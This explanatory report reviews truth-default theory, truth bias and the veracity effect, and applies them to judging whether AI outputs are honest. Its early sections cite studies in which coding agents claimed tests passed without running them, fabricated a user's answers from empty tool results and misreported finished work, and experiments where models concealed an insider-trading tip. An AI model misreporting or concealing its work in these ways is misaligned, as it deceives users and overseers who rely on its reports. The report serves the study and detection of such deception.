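# Truth-default theory, truth bias and lie base rates in judging AI outputs

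## What it means to judge whether an output is honest

Truth-default theory, developed by communication researcher Timothy Levine, describes how people judge one another's honesty. As Levine explains in *Deception and Deception Detection*, people presume that what others tell them is honest, and give up that presumption only in certain situations. The habit serves them well because most communication is honest, but it also lets the occasional lie through. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well people tell lies from truths and how much the result depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are lies. They have found that people do little better than chance. This research now matters for AI because AI systems write accounts of what they have done, and somebody has to decide whether to believe them.

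A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to fix a bug in a billing program. The agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass, but the log of its commands contains no test run. A colleague who has to approve the change reads the report and approves the change without opening the log.

The case is invented, but studies have found similar ones. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents had to build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found cases in which agents claimed that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed that they had not.

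The colleague in effect called the report honest by approving the change, without ever asking whether it was. That makes the colleague a judge, which here means anyone who decides whether a message is honest or deceptive. An AI model that does this is an AI judge.

### Deception, lies and honest errors

Levine's 2014 paper *Truth-Default Theory* defines deception as misleading another person intentionally, knowingly or on purpose. A lie is a kind of deception in which the speaker presents an outright falsehood as true while knowing it is false. Honest communication lacks deceptive purpose, intent and awareness, though it can be inaccurate or leave things out. So a false message is an honest error if the sender neither knew it was false nor meant to mislead.

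If a human programmer in the agent's place wrote that the tests had passed when she had never run them, she would be lying. If she wrote instead that the test suite had been very stable lately, which was true, hoping her colleague would assume she had run it, she would be deceiving him without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls this paltering. If she ran the tests in the wrong folder, saw them pass and reported that, she would be honest even though her report was false.

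AI developers already sort outputs along similar lines. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues track twenty kinds of misbehaviour in conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a few of them are plainly about honesty. "Fabricated facts" means that the model presents something as true even though its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering) had indicated that it was not. "Misrepresenting work completion" means claiming to have finished an unfinished task. "Lying about tools" covers misstating tool outputs and reporting results that no tool returned. The missing test run could go under either of the last two.

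In each of these categories, the message conflicts with a record. The record is the model's reasoning in the case of the fabricated fact, and its actions in the case of the unfinished work. A mere mistake has no such record. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty because it learned the wrong year in training, nothing in its reasoning points to the right one.

In practice, graders need finer criteria. Under the rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), they compare the answer with the reasoning the model settled on and ignore its tentative thoughts, so a model that considers a deceptive plan and then drops it doesn't count as deceptive. Even a flat contradiction between reasoning and answer doesn't count as deception if a typo or a mixed-up option label could explain it.

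The most useful rule for judging reports of work comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions. It judges whether a false claim is serious by whether the agent had anything it could have misread, such as an exit code, a log line or partial output. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken, and all sixteen calls came back empty. After each call, the agent wrote down a specific choice the user had supposedly made, and it saved these choices to a file as the user's decisions. The agent could not have mistaken empty results for specific answers, and the study classes this as fabrication.

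*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do files alongside six existing ones and reported that the total had gone from six to fourteen. The files were real and only the sum was wrong, which looks like an honest error. Yang and colleagues still count the report as "unfaithful", their term for any false or unsupported claim that an agent makes about its own work. This category is broader than deception, so a count of unfaithful reports will be higher than a count of deceptive ones.

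### Whether deception requires intent

Levine's definitions depend on what the speaker intended or knew. So does the traditional philosophical definition of deception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a person can deceive by mistake. If Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her, they say that she has deceived him, though many others say that she has only misled him.

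AI researchers disagree more sharply, because nobody knows quite what a model's intention would be. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the intentional definition as the standard view and distinguishes lying from error and role play. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both an intention and a behaviour, so the model must deliberately try to create or maintain a belief that it considers false.

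*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the best argument for requiring more than behavioural evidence before calling an output deceptive. In its example, a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program trades and conceals the trade. Anyone who judges by results alone will call those runs deceitful, but nothing in the program picks concealment because of its effect on the user. Language models have a little of this randomness because they usually pick each word at random from a weighted set of candidates. In Shkolnikov's experiments, models sometimes gave a false answer about an equipment log in the prompt even though they had ranked the true answer higher.

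Other researchers define deception by its effects. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it, without reference to intentions, as signals from a system that lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts a definition by Ward and colleagues in which the deceiver "intentionally" causes the other party's decision. The adapted version omits "intentionally" and calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false proposition but does not itself operate as though the proposition were true.

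Much of this disagreement is about which question to answer. Someone who wants to know *why* a model produced a falsehood has to find the mechanism through experiments. Shkolnikov had two models play a trader who has received an inside tip, and varied whether the manager reading the trader's report already knew about it. When the manager did not know, one model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher, and the other's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the chance to mislead someone influenced the answer, although the effect nearly vanished for one model when the question was phrased negatively. The experiment required many controlled repetitions and access to the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer.

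A reviewer with only one report cannot establish intent. Full conversation logs do not settle the matter either, since nearly half of the causes that Tang and colleagues recorded for inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine". If judges had to establish it, they would hardly ever reach a verdict. The reviewer needs to know whether the report matches the record, and Shkolnikov grants that a behavioural definition is useful for classifying risks.

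This report therefore uses a behavioural definition. A deceptive output is an AI output that misrepresents what the system's own reasoning, actions or records show, as distinct from a plain error. An agent's claim about a test run that never happened misrepresents the log, whether or not the colleague believed it and whether or not the tests would have passed. The definition also covers the coin-tossing program, so calling an output deceptive in this sense implies nothing about what the system wants, or whether it wants anything.

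### The four outcomes of a verdict

A message is honest or deceptive, and a judge calls it one or the other, which gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a judge gives a verdict on each of 100 messages, of which 90 are honest and 10 are deceptive.

| Judge's verdict | 90 honest messages | 10 deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Honest" | 72 correctly accepted | 6 missed |
| "Deceptive" | 18 false alarms | 4 caught |

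Truth accuracy, written T, is the share of honest messages that the judge correctly calls honest, here 72 out of 90, or 0.80. Lie accuracy, written L, is the share of deceptive messages that the judge correctly calls deceptive, here 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Despite its traditional name, L covers every deceptive message, including those that contain no outright lie. A false alarm is an honest message that the judge calls deceptive. The false alarm rate is 18 out of 90, or 0.20, and it always equals 1 − T.

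The base rate of deception, π, is the share of messages in the set that are deceptive, here 10 out of 100, or 0.10. It is a property of the messages, so it doesn't depend on who judges them. This example uses 0.10 to keep the arithmetic easy, but deceptive outputs from current AI systems are far rarer.

The colleague who approved the untested change belongs in the top row, because accepting a message without thinking about it has the same result as examining it and judging it honest. This case adds one to the six misses.

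Anyone filling in such a table must first decide what counts as one message. Williams and colleagues count single turns by the assistant, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts whole sessions, and Yang and colleagues count both reports and the separate claims within them. This choice can change π a lot, so a base rate quoted without its unit is close to meaningless. For example, if one turn in a forty-turn session is deceptive, the whole session counts as deceptive, but only 2.5% of its turns do.

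Someone must also sort the messages into the two columns, and that person needs better evidence than the judge has. Sometimes that evidence does not exist. Yang and colleagues started with 395 disputed claims that the agents had conceded or corrected when a user challenged them. Even among these, which should be the easy cases, they could not classify 56 because the records did not show what state the work had been in.

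### Who judges, and what they can see

The evidence available to a judge varies widely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records that a coding session leaves: the plan the agent states, the log of what it did, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log as the work happens, so the log can serve as a check on the other two. Some systems also expose the model's reasoning, but the model writes that too.

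Paid raters generally see the least evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare answers and the training procedure pushes the model towards the sort they prefer. A rater typically sees only the user's request and the candidate answers, so the claim "all tests pass" reads the same whether it is true or false. Raters are usually choosing the better answer rather than judging honesty, so a judgement about honesty affects their choice only if they think to make one.

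Users of coding agents often look at less than they could. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. An agent's report alone gives users little to judge by. Across 5,851 real sessions, the agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven, and an AI model that had only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. But users, unlike raters, can try the result. In a case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent said that its change would ensure that some missing database tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Researchers learn of such failures only when the user complains in the conversation, so Tang and colleagues' data miss developers who discard the work without comment.

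Auditors, whether they work for the developer or outside it, compare the message with the records. The annotation by Yang and colleagues was a small audit of this kind. One researcher checked 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second verified the results. An auditor with the log can settle the opening case in a minute by searching for a test command. Fabricated facts are harder to identify because only the model's reasoning distinguishes them from mistakes, and outsiders seldom see much of it. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests it was a summary rather than the reasoning itself.

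An AI judge's evidence depends on what its operator supplies, and a judge that receives only the final answer is in no better position to assess honesty than the paid rater. Williams and colleagues used graders built on the model GPT-5 Thinking to study about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, far more than human auditors could read. Each grader labelled only the last turn of a conversation, and the definition of a fabricated fact directed it to look for evidence in the chain of thought. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the model Opus 5 judged whole transcripts, including tool outputs and any reasoning they contained. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each verdict of severe misbehaviour before deciding whether to uphold it.

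## The truth default and the theories that compete with it

The colleague who approved the untested billing change could have opened the log but didn't. Levine would say the colleague most likely saw nothing to check because they never wondered whether the agent's report was honest, not because they were careless. In *When to believe lies*, he illustrates this with his own readers. He mentions that he wrote a book called *Duped*, then remarks a little later that most of them will not have wondered until that moment whether he really did.

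Levine's 2014 paper sets out truth-default theory in fourteen propositions, and his book *Duped* (2019) gives the full version, with 50 studies and experiments. Rival theorists mostly agree that people tend to believe what others tell them, but disagree about why and about whether people watch for lies at the same time.

### From passive belief to a verdict

The process starts with passive belief, in which a person hears or reads a message and takes it as honest without deciding to. Levine thinks this is sensible, partly because people who checked every message would find it hard to cooperate.

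Something may then make the person wonder whether the message is honest. Levine calls this a trigger. A weak trigger may have no effect, but a strong enough one pushes the person over a threshold into suspicion, where they suspend belief and consider that the message could be honest or deceptive. A suspicious person looks for evidence or searches memory for it, considering what the speaker stood to gain, how the speaker came across, what other people have said, and whether the message is coherent and fits the facts.

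If the evidence of deceit passes a second, higher threshold, the person judges the message deceptive. If the evidence points to honesty, the person actively judges the message honest. Often the evidence is inconclusive, and the person eventually stops being suspicious and goes back to believing.

Suppose the colleague notices that the agent claims to have run the whole test suite in four seconds, when it normally takes ten minutes. This is odd enough that the colleague opens the log. If the log contains no test command, the colleague judges the report deceptive. If it shows that the agent split the tests across many machines, the report was honest. If the log is forty pages long and a meeting is about to start, the colleague may give up and approve the change anyway.

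A person can accept a message without questioning it, after checking it and finding it sound, or after questioning it but not finding enough evidence to settle the question. Levine counts the first and last as the truth default.

Suspicion can also come late. Park, Levine and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had discovered lies in everyday life. Most of the lies had come to light well afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicted the liar. Users catch a coding agent in much the same way when they restart a server and find errors the agent said it had fixed.

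Targow (2020), the defence lawyer in a Californian murder appeal, used the theory in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*. The trial judge had made the defence delay its opening statement until the prosecution had finished its case. Targow argued that the jurors had therefore heard an important prosecution witness without any context for doubting her. Levine's work supports his point about the value of context, but supports his point about timing less clearly, because Levine expects people to become suspicious long after a lie if new information gives them cause.

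### What makes people suspicious

Levine lists five kinds of trigger:

- The speaker has a visible motive to lie.
- The speaker comes across as dishonest, for example by seeming nervous.
- The message contradicts itself.
- The message conflicts with something the listener already knows.
- Someone else warns the listener that the speaker may be lying.

Most of these carry over easily to a coding agent's report. The agent might give two different totals for the same tests, report success while an error message is still on the screen, or have misled a teammate last week. Demeanour carries over badly because the reader of a written report can't see a face or hear a voice.

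Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair gave the most detailed account of motive as a trigger, which they call the projected motive model. In three experiments, Levine and other colleagues found that people were almost always honest when the truth served their goals but often lied when it got in the way. In the model, listeners know this, so they put themselves in the speaker's position and become more suspicious if the truth would be awkward for the speaker.

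Confessions and denials make a good test because a guilty person has an obvious reason to deny cheating, while an innocent person has no obvious reason to confess to it. In three experiments, Levine, Kim and Blair found that people almost universally believed confessions and doubted denials more often. Judging statements by motive predictably leads people to accept false confessions and doubt truthful denials.

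People seem unaware of how much they rely on motive. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes a survey that asked 4,840 people in 75 countries how they could tell when someone was lying. Nearly 64% said liars avoid eye contact, and fewer than 1% mentioned a motive to lie. The experiments on confessions show that people do use motives, so they don't accurately describe how they judge whether someone is lying.

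Listeners also project motives onto accusers. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* reports an experiment in which 209 voters saw a news interview where a journalist challenged a politician's honesty. Whether they believed the accusation depended on whether they thought the journalist had a motive to deceive. A third party's warning therefore works as a trigger only if the listener trusts the third party.

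### The truth default is not the truth bias

Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, recalls that he first planned to call his work "Truth Bias Theory". A colleague suggested "default", which Levine thought captured the idea better and sounded less like a criticism. The two terms also have different meanings, though writers often use them interchangeably.

The truth default is a state of mind in which a person accepts a message without considering that it might be deceptive. The truth bias, written B, is the share of all judged messages that a judge calls honest, whether or not they are. To measure B, researchers have to ask people whether messages are honest, and asking is enough to make them think about deceit. An experiment that finds a truth bias therefore measures how people judge messages once they are already thinking about lies, not how often they would think about lies unprompted.

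The truth default and truth bias could each exist without the other. A customs officer may think about deceit all day and still wave most travellers through because she believes most are honest. Someone else may never think about deceit unless asked, but then judge half of what they hear to be true and half to be false.

Levine believes in both the truth default and the truth bias, and thinks the first partly explains the second. He also predicts B would be much higher if experiments did not bring deceit to mind. But he does not think the truth bias vanishes when the truth default does. In his first deception experiment, which he and Steven McCornack published in 1990, even the participants they had made highly suspicious remained truth-biased.

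### How often deceit comes to mind unprompted

For decades, lie-detection researchers asked every participant whether the speaker was lying, so nobody learned how often people would have wondered without being asked. David Clare and Levine set out to measure this and published a journal article on it, *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019). Clare's *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (2014) gives figures for two early experiments.

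In the first, 72 participants watched taped interviews in which people talked about their own lives. The participants wrote down their thoughts and judged whether the speakers were honest. Some listed their thoughts before anyone had asked them about honesty, and others listed them afterwards. Coders then looked for any thought that mentioned truthfulness, deceit, belief or disbelief. Participants who listed their thoughts first mentioned these for 4.23% of the messages (a message was one question and its answer), compared with 23.93% for participants who had already judged the speakers' honesty.

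In the second experiment, 68 participants interviewed a research assistant face to face and reported their thoughts aloud. This time the figures were under 1% before the question about honesty and 8.46% after it. The figure before the question was not statistically distinguishable from zero. According to Levine, the speakers in this research said false and implausible things as well as true and plausible ones, so the participants had something to doubt.

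For his dissertation, Clare asked whether people would think about honesty more if the message mattered to them. He showed 186 undergraduates a ten-minute job interview with another student. Some believed she was applying to be a research assistant, a job that wouldn't affect them. Others believed she was applying for a seat on a student advisory board, which Clare chose because students in earlier tests rated it as the most relevant to their lives. He also told a third of the participants that she might be somewhat deceptive and that they should try to tell whether she was lying.

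The stakes made almost no difference to how often participants thought about honesty. They listed an average of 0.72 thoughts about it when the job did not affect them and 0.81 when it did, out of about seven relevant thoughts each. The instruction to look for lies had a clearer effect, raising the average from 0.57 to 1.17. Even so, people who had just heard that the applicant might deceive them thought mostly about other things. Across the whole study, 59.1% of participants mentioned honesty at least once, about the same share as commented on the applicant's low neckline (59.7%).

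Clare gives several reasons for caution about the stakes. The students in the high-stakes group rated the job's relevance to them at only 4.03 on a seven-point scale, so they may not have cared much. Job applicants also have an obvious motive to exaggerate, which may have made everyone somewhat suspicious from the start, so that raising the stakes made little difference.

Clare also gave participants a questionnaire on how much they had considered the applicant's honesty. Those who had not been told to look for lies still averaged 5.26 out of 7, though they hardly mentioned honesty when listing their thoughts. The two measures were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.33. People may overstate how vigilant they were once a questionnaire raises the subject, or passing doubts may be too faint to end up on a list. Clare could not rule out either explanation. The percentages from the thought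 lists are therefore safest to read as a measure of how often doubt was prominent enough for people to mention it, which is less often than it crossed their minds.

Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore (2020), in *The Truth-Default and Video Clips*, used more varied material. Each participant watched one of six clips, which included educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an absurd satire of such a report. Participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers ran an automated search of these lists for words connected with deception. They found little sign of disbelief for any clip except the satire, and even the satire did not make everyone sceptical. A word search will miss some doubts, since a viewer can write "yeah, right" without using any word for lying. But it would miss such doubts about the satire too, so the difference between the clips is still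 informative.

Surprisingly, viewers of the political speeches rarely wrote about deceit, even though politicians have about as visible a motive to mislead as anyone and motive comes first on Levine's list of triggers. Either the viewers did not think of the motive, or it was too weak a trigger to make them suspicious.

Levine's favourite example in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) is that psychologists often use confederates, research assistants who pose as ordinary participants, and real participants almost never suspect them. Levine writes that accuracy in this situation is "near zero, not 54%", where 54% is the average in experiments that ask people to spot lies. The comparison is a little unfair, because that average covers both honest and deceptive messages, while the confederates are all deceiving. Levine also doesn't report how many participants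 detected them. Still, experiments that use confederates would fail if participants routinely checked whether the person beside them was genuine.

Together, these findings are good evidence that people seldom think about deceit when they have no particular reason to. They are weaker evidence for Levine's stronger claim that the possibility does not come to mind at all. The participants were mostly students judging strangers, and little depended on whether they were right.

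### Gilbert, Street and Fricker

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that nobody can understand a claim without believing it, at least for a moment. Rejecting the claim is a separate, later step that takes effort. Gilbert took the idea from the philosopher Spinoza, so psychologists call it the Spinozan account. On this view, even a person who knows that a lie is coming will believe it at first. Levine acknowledges Gilbert as an influence, but in Levine's theory a suspicious listener can withhold belief.

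In *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector"), the psychologist Chris Street (2015) denies that people have any such default. He distinguishes information about the particular statement, such as a confession that it was false or the amount of detail it contains, from information about statements in general, such as the knowledge that most people are honest or that salespeople often exaggerate. People rely on information about the particular statement when it is good, and rely more on what they know in general as it gets worse.

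On this account, the truth bias is an informed guess. Behaviour reveals very little about whether someone is lying, and most people are honest most of the time, so "honest" is the best guess without better evidence. The same reasoning would make people lean towards "deceptive" where they expected lies. A reviewer who had only a coding agent's report would guess from how reliable such reports usually are, and would stop guessing after reading the log.

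The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker wants to explain when a listener is justified in believing what someone says. Her answer, as Graham describes it, is that ordinary listeners monitor speakers for signs of insincerity. In a process somewhat like perception, the listener picks up cues in the speaker's manner, which lead to a conscious impression such as "I didn't like the look of him". In Fricker's view, few people are expert at hiding insincerity, and a speaker's manner very often betrays it. If she is right, someone who believes a speaker without apparent thought may still have checked for signs of insincerity.

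The accounts lead to different expectations in three situations.

| Account | Nobody asks about honesty | The judge expects lies | One cue settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | Deceit rarely comes to mind | The expectation is a trigger, so belief weakens | High accuracy once the judge considers the cue |
| Gilbert | The judge believes each claim on understanding it | Belief still comes first, and disbelief takes extra effort | The judge can reject a lie, but only as a second step |
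| Street | No specific prediction | The judge leans towards "deceptive" as easily as towards "honest" elsewhere | The judge relies on the cue, and accuracy is near perfect |
| Fricker | The judge monitors the speaker anyway | No specific prediction | The speaker's manner often provides the cue |

### When people expect lies

Gilbert's account is weakest when people expect lies. If belief always came first, calling a message deceptive should take longer than calling it honest, but Street cites several studies that found no such delay. When the situation led people to expect lies, they leaned towards "deceptive" from the start of the judgement, as quickly and easily as people in other situations lean towards "honest". Police officers, who expect many of the people they question to lie, also show a lie bias. *Extending Truth-Default Theory to Misinformation* notes that some findings about misinformation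 challenge the conclusion that people are truth-biased.

If disbelief takes effort, as Gilbert claims, distracted people should tend to keep believing what they are told. Street describes a 1997 experiment by Millar and Millar in which suspicious participants judged statements while also doing a mental task. Those with the heavier task made 7.4% more lie judgements than those with the lighter one. The difference was not statistically significant, but Gilbert's account predicts fewer lie judgements, not more. Nadarevic and Erdfelder, whom Street also cites, suggest that the evidence for Gilbert's account comes from situations in which people knew nothing about the subject and the statements were uninformative. His account may hold in those situations, but they are far from the only ones in which people understand statements.

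These tests count less against Levine's theory. The participants knew that they were supposed to judge honesty, so they had already left the truth default, and an expectation of lies would count as a trigger anyway. In 2015 Street could not tell whether Levine thought that disbelief took more effort than belief, but in his 2021 article Levine writes that suspicion, doubt and distrust "require activation and cognitive effort". Quick and easy lie judgements seem to conflict with that statement. Levine could answer that the effort goes into becoming suspicious, and that participants don't need to make that effort when an experiment has already led them to expect lies.

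The lie bias itself is harder for truth-default theory to explain. Levine reports that he has never seen one in his own data, and his theory gives a person who leaves the truth default no particular reason to lean toward disbelief. Street's account explains why police officers would, but it does not easily explain why making people suspicious often reduces their truth bias without reversing it. Street suggests that they may be combining the new suspicion with their older belief that most people are honest.

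Street's best evidence that the truth bias is a guess comes from experiments with Daniel Richardson that varied the available answers. Participants who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" were truth-biased, but the bias shrank when participants could also answer "unsure". People who had truly accepted the statements would have had little reason to choose "unsure", so this counts against Gilbert. It also raises a difficulty for the part of Levine's definition that says people who question a message and find no evidence against it go back to believing it, since many participants chose to remain undecided when they could. The experiments do not refute Levine, because he allows for a period of suspended belief and does not specify how long it lasts.

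Another possible explanation for the truth bias is that people judge hastily. *The Source of the Truth Bias* reports three experiments in which the bias declined, but the decline did not depend on how much time people had to think. A fourth experiment indicated that the bias depended on whether the statement seemed internally consistent. Levine can accept this result because a consistent statement lacks one of the triggers, and Street can accept it because consistency is information about the statement.

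### When a cue is decisive

People can judge honesty accurately in some conditions. Street describes an experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues (2013) in which participants learned what incentive each speaker had to lie. The incentive perfectly predicted whether the speaker was lying, and participants' judgments were almost perfectly accurate. In research by Levine and colleagues, experts who could freely question possible cheaters reached more than 90% accuracy.

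These results do little to decide between Levine and Street. Street expects people to rely on a good cue when they have one, and Levine has always held that people detect lies well when they use evidence, context and skilful questions. Another result from Bond's experiment is a bigger problem for Street's theory. When participants could see the speakers' behaviour as well as learn the incentives, accuracy dropped to just under 80%. They let a worse cue interfere with a perfect one. Street replies that his theory concerns the trade-off between information about a statement and general knowledge, not how people choose among several cues to the same statement. The reply is fair, but it means the theory does not cover a common situation, roughly that of a reviewer who has both a fluent, confident report and a log that contradicts it.

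The same experiments count against Fricker's view, because participants did well when they knew the speakers' incentives or questioned the speakers, and worse when they also watched how the speakers behaved. Graham also draws on Bond and Bella DePaulo's analysis of 206 studies with more than 24,000 judges, in which people who judged messages as they saw or heard them were right about 54% of the time. Police officers and other professionals did no better than students. Levine's explanation is that some people look honest and others look shifty whatever they say, so listeners learn much less from a speaker's manner than they otherwise could.

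Fricker has objected that laboratory results may not apply to ordinary life. She compares them to a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine. Its perception is always wrong, but that doesn't show how well perception works in normal conditions. Graham replies that the research covered police interrogations, lies to lovers and lies told by murderers, as well as students reciting harmless lies, and that the detection rates hardly changed.

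This refutes the claim that monitoring a speaker's manner is reliable. Low accuracy doesn't show whether people monitor at all, though, since someone can watch closely for the wrong signs. The thought lists are evidence against constant *conscious* monitoring, but Fricker could reply that most monitoring is unconscious and people notice it only when something seems wrong, so they would usually not list it.

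Levine's theory needs something similar. A contradiction can make a listener suspicious only if the listener notices it, so listeners must be comparing what a speaker says with what came before while they are still in the truth default. Levine can say that this is just ordinary comprehension, because people have to follow a story to understand it. That seems right to me for many triggers, but it brings his view closer to Fricker's. They still disagree over whether listeners look for deceit in particular, and the evidence that listeners seldom mention deceit favours Levine.

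### Whether anything can count as a trigger

Street's main objection to truth-default theory is that it describes lie detection in detail but makes few predictions that could turn out wrong. Levine says his list of triggers is incomplete, so if someone disbelieves a message when none of the five listed triggers was present, a defender of the theory can add a sixth. If a listed trigger was present and the person still believed the message, the defender can say the trigger was not strong enough, as with the political speeches. Street nevertheless calls the theory a useful framework that brings together decades of work.

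Levine's 2021 article does not address this objection, but it makes predictions that could fail. If nothing prompts people to think about deceit, they should believe honest and deceptive messages alike. If researchers ask for a quick, intuitive verdict, accuracy should depend on whether the speakers happen to look as honest as they are. If people think carefully, accuracy should depend on how much the message's content, combined with its context, reveals about its honesty. The first prediction would be seriously undermined if people often raised the possibility of deceit while watching an ordinary interview.

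Clare's dissertation also shows that researchers do not accept every proposed trigger. He predicted that personal stakes would make people think about honesty, tested the prediction, and reported that stakes did not have this effect. The objection is strongest when someone names a trigger only after seeing who became suspicious, and weak against an experiment that introduces a contradiction or a warning and then measures the effect.

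Street's account has a version of the same weakness. He admits that it does not specify how people choose among or combine different kinds of general knowledge. The account can therefore explain a truth bias by the belief that most people are honest, and a lie bias by some local reason for distrust. He proposes a numerical test, in which people's reliance on general knowledge should rise steadily as cues about the particular statement get worse. In 2015, however, he knew of no published data testing it. Levine and Street (2024) have since jointly compared the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*, tracing them to different scholarly traditions.

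The evidence for triggers has a more specific gap. Levine's 2014 paper supports them mainly with experiments in which a warning or a visible motive made people call fewer messages honest. The researchers asked participants to judge whether messages were honest, so the participants were already thinking about deceit. The results show that warnings and motives change people's judgments, which Street would also expect, but not that a warning or motive makes people start to consider deceit.

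That requires researchers to introduce a possible trigger and record what people think before anyone asks them about honesty. The satirical video meets this requirement, since it made most viewers doubt without a prompt. Among participants who listed their thoughts first, Clare's warning about the applicant roughly doubled thoughts about honesty, from 0.42 to 0.79, but the warning also told them to look for lies. His test of personal stakes found almost no effect. Clare concluded that "the field still does not know what instigates" thoughts about honesty, apart from instructing people or asking them leading questions.

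## Truth bias and the veracity effect

Most lie-detection experiments ask people to judge whether each message is honest or a lie. For decades, researchers summarized the results as the percentage of correct judgments. That overall figure doesn't show how much more accurately people judge honest messages than lies.

### How the veracity effect came to light

Levine traces the term "truth bias" to a 1986 paper by Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks. Early research treated the bias as a flaw that made people worse at catching lies. McCornack therefore wondered whether a warning would help, and he and Levine tested this in a 1990 experiment. The warning weakened the truth bias but did not make people more accurate overall.

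Levine writes that he came to see this result differently about a decade later because Hee Sun Park, then a master's student at the University of Hawaii, had the idea that accuracy depends on whether the message is honest. A suspicious judge catches more lies but also disbelieves more honest people, and the gains and losses cancel out.

Levine, Park and McCornack published the idea in 1999 and named it the veracity effect. In all three of their studies, truth accuracy was well above 50%, while lie accuracy was often significantly below 50%. When they changed the mix of truths and lies, overall accuracy rose with the share of honest messages. They suggested that a message's honesty may be the best single predictor of whether a judge gets it right.

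Serota (2011), in *Marketing Deception*, explains why researchers had paid little attention to this before. Most earlier experiments had shown judges equal numbers of truths and lies and had reported accuracy within a narrow range, which made accuracy look like a stable fact about human ability.

### What the largest meta-analysis found

The 54% average mentioned earlier comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. It included only adults who judged strangers in real time, without training or aids such as a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages that lasted just under a minute.

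Most of the 292 groups of judges scored close to that average. More than three quarters scored above 50%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The best group reached 73% and the worst 31%.

Bond and DePaulo could calculate accuracy separately for honest and deceptive messages in 207 groups of judges. These judges correctly classified 61.34% of honest messages and 47.55% of deceptive ones, and they called 56.86% of all messages honest. (The abstract gives the figure for lies as 47%, which is how most people quote it.) Earlier reviews had found the same pattern. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2000 review by Vrij, which averaged nine studies and found 67% accuracy for truths and 44% for lies.

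Lack of incentive may not explain why the judges did badly, although only about 12% of the groups had any special incentive to succeed. *Why Don't People Lie More?* reports an experiment in which researchers rewarded people for correctly judging 200 videos of students describing news events truthfully or falsely, and the judges still did little better than chance. The students, who had an incentive to be convincing, expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, so they overestimated how easily viewers could tell the two apart.

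A lack of visual information doesn't seem to be the problem either. In controlled comparisons, people who read transcripts distinguished truths from lies better than people who watched video without sound, and about as well as people who could both see and hear the speaker. A reviewer with only a written report may therefore miss little by not seeing the author's face, at least when the author is a stranger.

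Of the 384 groups in the whole meta-analysis, 343 judged sets that were half truths and half lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-analyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of truth-default theory and discusses the implications of this "ubiquitous" design. Levine thinks conclusions about accuracy at one base rate do not apply at another. If he is right, the 54% accuracy figure describes people judging an even mix of truths and lies, which they rarely encounter elsewhere.

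### How accuracy and bias determine the rest

In an evenly split set, overall accuracy (A), truth bias (B), truth accuracy (T) and lie accuracy (L) are so closely linked that any two of them determine the others. The judge is right about a share T of the honest half and a share L of the deceptive half, so

A = (T + L) / 2.

The judge says "honest" to a share T of the honest half and, mistakenly, to a share 1 − L of the deceptive half, so

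B = (T + 1 − L) / 2.

Adding the two equations gives A + B = T + 0.5, and subtracting the second from the first gives A − B = L − 0.5. Therefore

T = A + B − 0.5 and L = A − B + 0.5.

With Bond and DePaulo's rounded figures for overall accuracy (A = 0.54) and the proportion of messages judged honest (B = 0.57), the equations give an accuracy of 0.61 for truths (T) and 0.47 for lies (L), as expected. Vrij's review also reported that judges called 61.5% of messages honest. With that figure and an overall accuracy of 55.5%, the equations give exactly his 67% for truths and 44% for lies.

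Subtracting L from T gives T − L = 2B − 1, so in an evenly split set the veracity effect is the truth bias in another form. Anyone who says "honest" more than half the time on such a set must do better on truths than on lies. The empirical finding is that people lean towards "honest". The 1999 paper's warning about averages still holds, because an overall accuracy of 54% describes neither people's accuracy on truths nor their accuracy on lies.

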